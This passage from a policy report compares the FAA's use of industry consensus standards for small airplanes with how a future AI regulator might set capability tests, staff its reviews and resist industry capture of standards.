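The decision also weakens one of the best testimonials for the new rules. In 2020 a company developing an electric air taxi told GAO that Amendment 23-64 had let it pursue certification sooner, and that it would otherwise have gone to another country first. The flexible rules probably helped the company start, but this kind of aircraft still had to change regulatory routes two years later.

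Overall, the new Part 23 has kept up with gradual change better than the old one did. But the manufacturer of a really new design still depends on individual decisions by FAA specialists, much as it did when the FAA wrote special conditions.

### What 18 months means for AI

The latest gap between FAA acceptances is 18 months, which is short for airplane design but long for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

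Suppose a regulator accepts a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The hardest tasks in the test would take a skilled person eight hours, and the best model has a time horizon of one hour on such tasks. If time horizons on these tasks grow as fast as on METR's, the best model will complete half of the hardest tasks after three doublings, or about 11 months. Soon after that, it will complete nearly all of them, and the test will no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is. A regulator that updated its standards every 18 months would then rely on an outdated test for several months.

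The AI standards most likely to go out of date are those tied to a level of capability, such as tests for dangerous skills and estimates of what an attacker can do with AI. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights, by contrast, does not become obsolete each time models can do longer tasks. Time horizons, which track the length of those tasks, measure ability, and danger does not necessarily grow in proportion.

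A regulator could leave some room for growth by including much longer tasks from the start. That would be expensive, since someone has to design tasks that take a skilled person several days and check how long people really need. Longer tasks would also help only with dangers the regulator had thought of.

### The staff and deadlines an AI regulator would need

The FAA's early trouble with staffing was tied to its choice of performance-based rules, because someone has to judge whether each proposed method achieves the objective. The regulation can adapt only as fast as those people can work. An AI regulator would probably need more reviewers for each application than the FAA does. Most small airplanes are conventional enough for accepted standards to cover most of the design. A new frontier model is more like an air taxi, because it may have abilities that no accepted test was designed for.

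The regulator should therefore have a permanent team that reviews proposed standards and methods, with a separate budget so that work on individual AI models does not displace these reviews. The FAA's review depended too heavily on one coordinator. The team would also need guidance and worked examples before the first application arrived. The FAA delayed its rule by eight months to train people, but its staff still found the training too general.

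Deadlines would help too. To revise its capability tests at least once every two doublings, the regulator would have about seven months for the whole cycle, including the time experts need to write the new test. The FAA's fastest review of a finished ASTM edition took that long by itself. For AI, it would be more realistic to update individual tests as they become outdated, instead of waiting for a complete new edition, and to require a decision on each within perhaps 60 or 90 days.

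The law would have to specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic acceptance would be dangerous, because an overworked regulator would approve tests nobody had examined. A safer rule would keep the existing test in force while it still works, and give each acceptance of a capability test an expiry date. After that date, a developer could not rely on a pass until the regulator had renewed or replaced the test. This would push developers to help write better tests, although it would also penalize them for the regulator's delays.

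The *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013* required the FAA to issue the new Part 23 by December 15, 2015, but the FAA published it more than a year late. An AI law should fund reviewers before its deadlines take effect, because a deadline is of little use without the staff to meet it. The law should also require the regulator to publish how long each review takes, starting with the first application.

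## Whether industry controls the standards

A regulator that relies on a private committee for technical detail gives the committee's members some influence over the rules. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which the rules or their enforcement favor the interests of the regulated companies over the public's.

If industry captures the standards, they could become too weak to protect the public, or they could keep out new competitors. A weak standard saves money for every manufacturer, including newcomers, but a standard that shuts out rivals may be very strict, as long as the established companies already meet it. So a committee that writes strict standards is not necessarily serving the public.

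### How capture could happen

Writing standards takes years of committee meetings, and companies with money at stake are the most willing to pay for it. Passengers want safe airplanes too, but hardly any would spend their own time and money on the wording of a stall test. Manufacturers can therefore end up with most of the votes, even on a committee that anyone may join.

Even if the votes are balanced, members depend on whoever has the data. Suppose only one company has tested a new type of battery, and it has done so for five years. Its draft will probably become the starting point for the standard. If the draft omits a failure that is expensive for the company to prevent, the standard will be too weak. If it requires a cooling system that the company has patented, rivals will have to license the patent or design around it. Other members may miss either problem because they don't have the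 test results.

Charging for standards makes both problems worse. A small company has to buy documents that its larger competitors helped write, and outside researchers are less likely to find a weakness in a standard they have to pay to read.

### The safeguards on Committee F44

Congress tried to prevent industry capture by defining "consensus standard" in its 2013 Act. Under this definition, which *A Break from Tradition* (Griffin and Takahashi, 2023) quotes in full, the organisation that writes the standards must operate transparently, consider a balanced set of interests, and provide due process and appeals. The Act allows, but does not require, the standards to include terms that make patent holders license their technology cheaply or for free.

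The Act does not define balance. Under ASTM's general rules for committees on products, manufacturers may not have more votes than all other members combined, and a committee must consider every negative vote that comes with a written reason. These rules stop manufacturers from outvoting everyone else, but they do not guarantee that anyone represents passengers. GAO describes F44's members as regulators from several countries, manufacturers, industry groups and aviation experts, and mentions no consumer organisations.

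F44 also has one subcommittee only for government members and another only for industry, so regulators can talk without manufacturers present. US officials abstain on ballots and attach comments. By abstaining, the FAA avoids voting for a standard that it will later have to judge, but it also gives up the chance to block a bad draft with a negative vote. Its main power is deciding afterwards whether to accept the standard.

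To use that power well, the FAA needs to know how the committee reached its decisions. FAA officials told GAO that they had been unable to send everyone who should attend the subcommittee meetings, because there were so many subcommittees and the budget was tight. One specialist who did attend said that he could contribute to the standards and then promptly agree to them when they reached the FAA. This is efficient, but someone who helped write a standard is not its ideal reviewer. The FAA could have the specialist explain the standard to a colleague who decides whether to accept it, though that takes more staff.

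### The case against private standards

Griffin and Takahashi, aerospace engineers at Arizona State University, believe that people should be able to read the law that governs them. The old Part 23 was about 190 pages long, and anyone could read it for free. The new one is 20 pages, and most of the detail is now in documents that ASTM sells. They argue that these documents are optional only in theory, because the old rules a manufacturer could fall back on will become increasingly outdated, and proposing an original method for every section is unrealistic.

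The FAA wrote in its May 2025 acceptance notice that conformity with the accepted standards is voluntary. Griffin and Takahashi are right that most manufacturers will in practice need at least some of these standards, but they underrate the old Part 23 text as an alternative for conventional airplanes.

Their complaint about price is also valid, but only for some readers. ASTM let people read its standards online for free while the FAA was taking comments on the 2016 rule. The FAA's later notices mention free online reading only for F3264, the standard that lists the others. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Low-Speed Flight Characteristics of Aircraft* (2025), one of the standards on that list, costs $104. Between the May 2025 and November 2026 lists, ASTM made technical revisions to 24 standards and added at least six. If each cost $104, a manufacturer would have paid about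 $3,100 to stay current. That is little compared with the cost of certifying an airplane, but enough to discourage a student or a safety researcher.

Griffin and Takahashi also doubt that manufacturers have gained much flexibility when only one organisation's standards are on offer. ASTM is still largely the only source. The FAA's acceptance notices have all covered ASTM standards, though some of these standards borrow tests from RTCA, another standards organisation. For example, FAA specialists point manufacturers to an RTCA document for lithium batteries.

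An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before it changes a regulation. In their most serious objection, Griffin and Takahashi argue that the new system lets the FAA change what manufacturers have to do without that process, by finding a like-minded organisation and accepting its standard.

The first acceptance notice, in 2018, partly answers them. The FAA gave the public two months to comment and said it might forward comments to the committee. But the standards were already in force, and the FAA announced further acceptances in 2020, 2024 and 2025 without requesting comments. It did request comments in 2017 on standards for light-sport aircraft, a category of small recreational aircraft, but later reported that it had received none. Perhaps nobody objected, but a request for comments is a poor test of public opinion when it comes after the decision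 and most people have to buy the documents.

Griffin and Takahashi conclude that the system may or may not survive a legal challenge. They thought that even without the 2013 Act, courts would probably have let the FAA use consensus standards under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so that argument in the FAA's favour has lost its force. The FAA's main defence is unaffected, because Congress explicitly ordered it to use consensus standards. A regulator that adopted private AI standards without such an order would have a weaker legal defence.

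### The stall standard

The best evidence that the FAA has not simply handed control of its rules to industry is its treatment of F3180, ASTM's standard for flight at low speed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The airplane may then roll and, in the worst case, spin. Under § 23.2150, the manufacturer of a single-engine airplane not meant for aerobatics must show that the airplane does not tend to depart from controlled flight by accident.

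The FAA accepted the 2016 edition of F3180. In 2020 the FAA passed over the 2019 edition and told manufacturers to keep using the older one. It declined to accept every option in the 2021 edition, first in its 2024 notice and again a year later. In November 2026 it finally accepted the 2025 edition, after rewriting or removing several parts:

- **Test limits.** In stalls below 25,000 feet, a pilot making normal use of the controls must be able to prevent more than 20 degrees of roll or change of heading. In a turning stall, the airplane must not bank more than 60 degrees into the turn or roll past level the other way, although a test pilot may accept some roll past level if there is enough control to keep it small.
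- **Spin resistance.** ASTM had tied this to a points system. The FAA replaced it with a set of flight manoeuvres, and decided that an airplane that passes them needs no additional safety features or enhanced stall warning.
- **Descent arrest systems.** The FAA does not count these systems, which slow a falling airplane, towards § 23.2150.

The FAA said in its list of accepted standards that it wanted to address loss of control at low altitude, which accounts for most loss-of-control accidents in small airplanes. Its decision on descent arrest systems also follows from the wording of the objective, because a parachute might save the people on board but does not stop the airplane from going out of control.

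These changes show that the FAA can overrule the committee, but not that it is always stricter. The list omits the test limits that the FAA replaced, so it does not show whether the new ones are tighter. The FAA removed a demand for extra equipment when it dropped the points system. This may have helped competition, since a small company with a spin-resistant design no longer has to add features it may not need.

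The example also supports Griffin and Takahashi's point about procedure. The FAA changed what a manufacturer has to demonstrate without amending Part 23. An agency with this power can correct an industry standard quickly, and it can use the same power to impose its own requirements just as quickly.

### What the FAA may miss

The FAA accepts most standards without changes. In 2018 it accepted 46 of 63 means of compliance as ASTM published them. In November 2026 it accepted about 30 standards, changing only "shall" to "must". This could mean that the committee does good work, or that the reviewers overlooked things.

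There are signs that industry sometimes does control the standards. In May 2024 the FAA accepted the 2023 edition of ASTM's standard for structural durability without changes, but a year later it required several changes to the same edition. One called for damaged structures to remain strong enough to carry loads sufficiently above the limit load. Similarly, the FAA accepted a guide to electrical loads unchanged in 2024 and 2025, then in 2026 told manufacturers to read "should" as "must" throughout. In both cases, a manufacturer could have used the uncorrected text in the meantime. The FAA deserves credit for looking again, but its acceptance of a standard does not mean that it has found every weakness.

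The committee doesn't always adopt the FAA's corrections, either. An ASTM standard offers simplified ways to calculate the loads on an airplane. In 2018 the FAA restricted most of them to slow airplanes in the two smallest certification levels, and it repeated the restriction in 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2026. ASTM revised the standard twice in that time, but the FAA still had to replace the same paragraphs.

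No independent study appears to have compared the F44 standards with the old Part 23 to see which is stricter. In 2018 the FAA found that the accepted standards provided at least the same level of safety as the old rules, but it was judging its own decision. An independent comparison would be the most direct test of whether the committee has weakened the rules. It would also be fairly easy, because the FAA has published tables that link the old sections to the new ones and the new ones to the standards.

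### When manufacturers check themselves

Light-sport aircraft show what can go wrong even if the standards are sound. Their manufacturers do not need a type certificate and instead declare that their aircraft meet ASTM standards the FAA has accepted. In an assessment published in 2010, the FAA found that most of the facilities it had visited could not fully substantiate those declarations.

The FAA had been relying on promises that many companies could not back up. Most of the aircraft may still have been safe, since a company can build a good airplane and keep poor records. Under Part 23, the FAA also decides whether each design complies, which gives it a second chance to catch problems. An AI law that let developers help write the standards and then certify themselves would lack that protection.

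### Why capture is a greater risk in AI

In aviation, outsiders can check a company's claims against decades of accident reports and public test data. AI has less of this evidence, and a handful of frontier developers hold most of the expertise and have models that outsiders can't study without their permission. If a developer tells a committee that a proposed test is impractical or that a safeguard works, the other members may have no way to check.

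The EU's experience suggests that balanced membership will also be difficult to achieve. JTC 21 is the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes AI standards. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society. These figures do not prove that the standards are weak. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and many of the companies have not developed a frontier model themselves but will have to follow the standards. Still, few of the members who draft the standards represent the public.

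Industry influence also starts well before a committee votes. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry could capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. These counts reflect what the experts worry about, not how often capture happens. But if the experts are right, a limit on companies' votes would leave most of these forms of influence in place.

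The experts in that study worried mainly about weak or missing regulation. Others worry that large developers want strict rules to hold back competitors. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

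The charge is plausible, because Anthropic already has safety staff and a newcomer would have to hire some. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the established companies seem comfortable with the idea. But the burdens would fall on Anthropic too, and outside testing and a government veto would be strange requests from a company trying to control its regulator. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but it does not make the rule wrong.

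Whether the plan would protect incumbents depends on details such as who writes the tests and which developers they cover. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt most small companies. A long list of compulsory procedures, written by the leading developers based on their own practices, would be much more suspicious.

### Which remedies would help

An AI regulator should have the FAA's power to accept part of a standard and rewrite the rest, and should use it against needless requirements as well as weak ones. It should publish the original wording beside each change, with its reasons, so that readers can see whether each change makes the standard stricter. Inviting comments for 30 days before acceptance would answer much of Griffin and Takahashi's objection and still leave time for a decision within 60 or 90 days.

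Free access is the easiest remedy. A government could pay the standards organisation to let everyone read the accepted texts, replacing its income from sales. The EU is under legal pressure to do something like this. Its Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Free access would help small developers directly, and it would let researchers look for weaknesses in the standards before an accident reveals them.

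Seats for public-interest members are useful only if those members are funded. If the FAA struggled to send enough people to F44's meetings, a small charity is unlikely to keep up with an AI committee and all its working groups. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. The funding should pay for full-time specialists and for computing power to run their own experiments, so that public-interest members don't have to depend on the companies for evidence when they vote.

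Independent testing does the most to reduce dependence on industry for standards. Testers can stage a theft of model weights to see whether the security standard works, regardless of who wrote it. A newcomer with an unusual method can also use the same test to show that its method works, without first persuading a committee of its competitors.

Where no good test exists, as with an AI system's honesty towards its overseers, a regulator has to rely much more on expert judgement, and most of the experts work for the companies it regulates.
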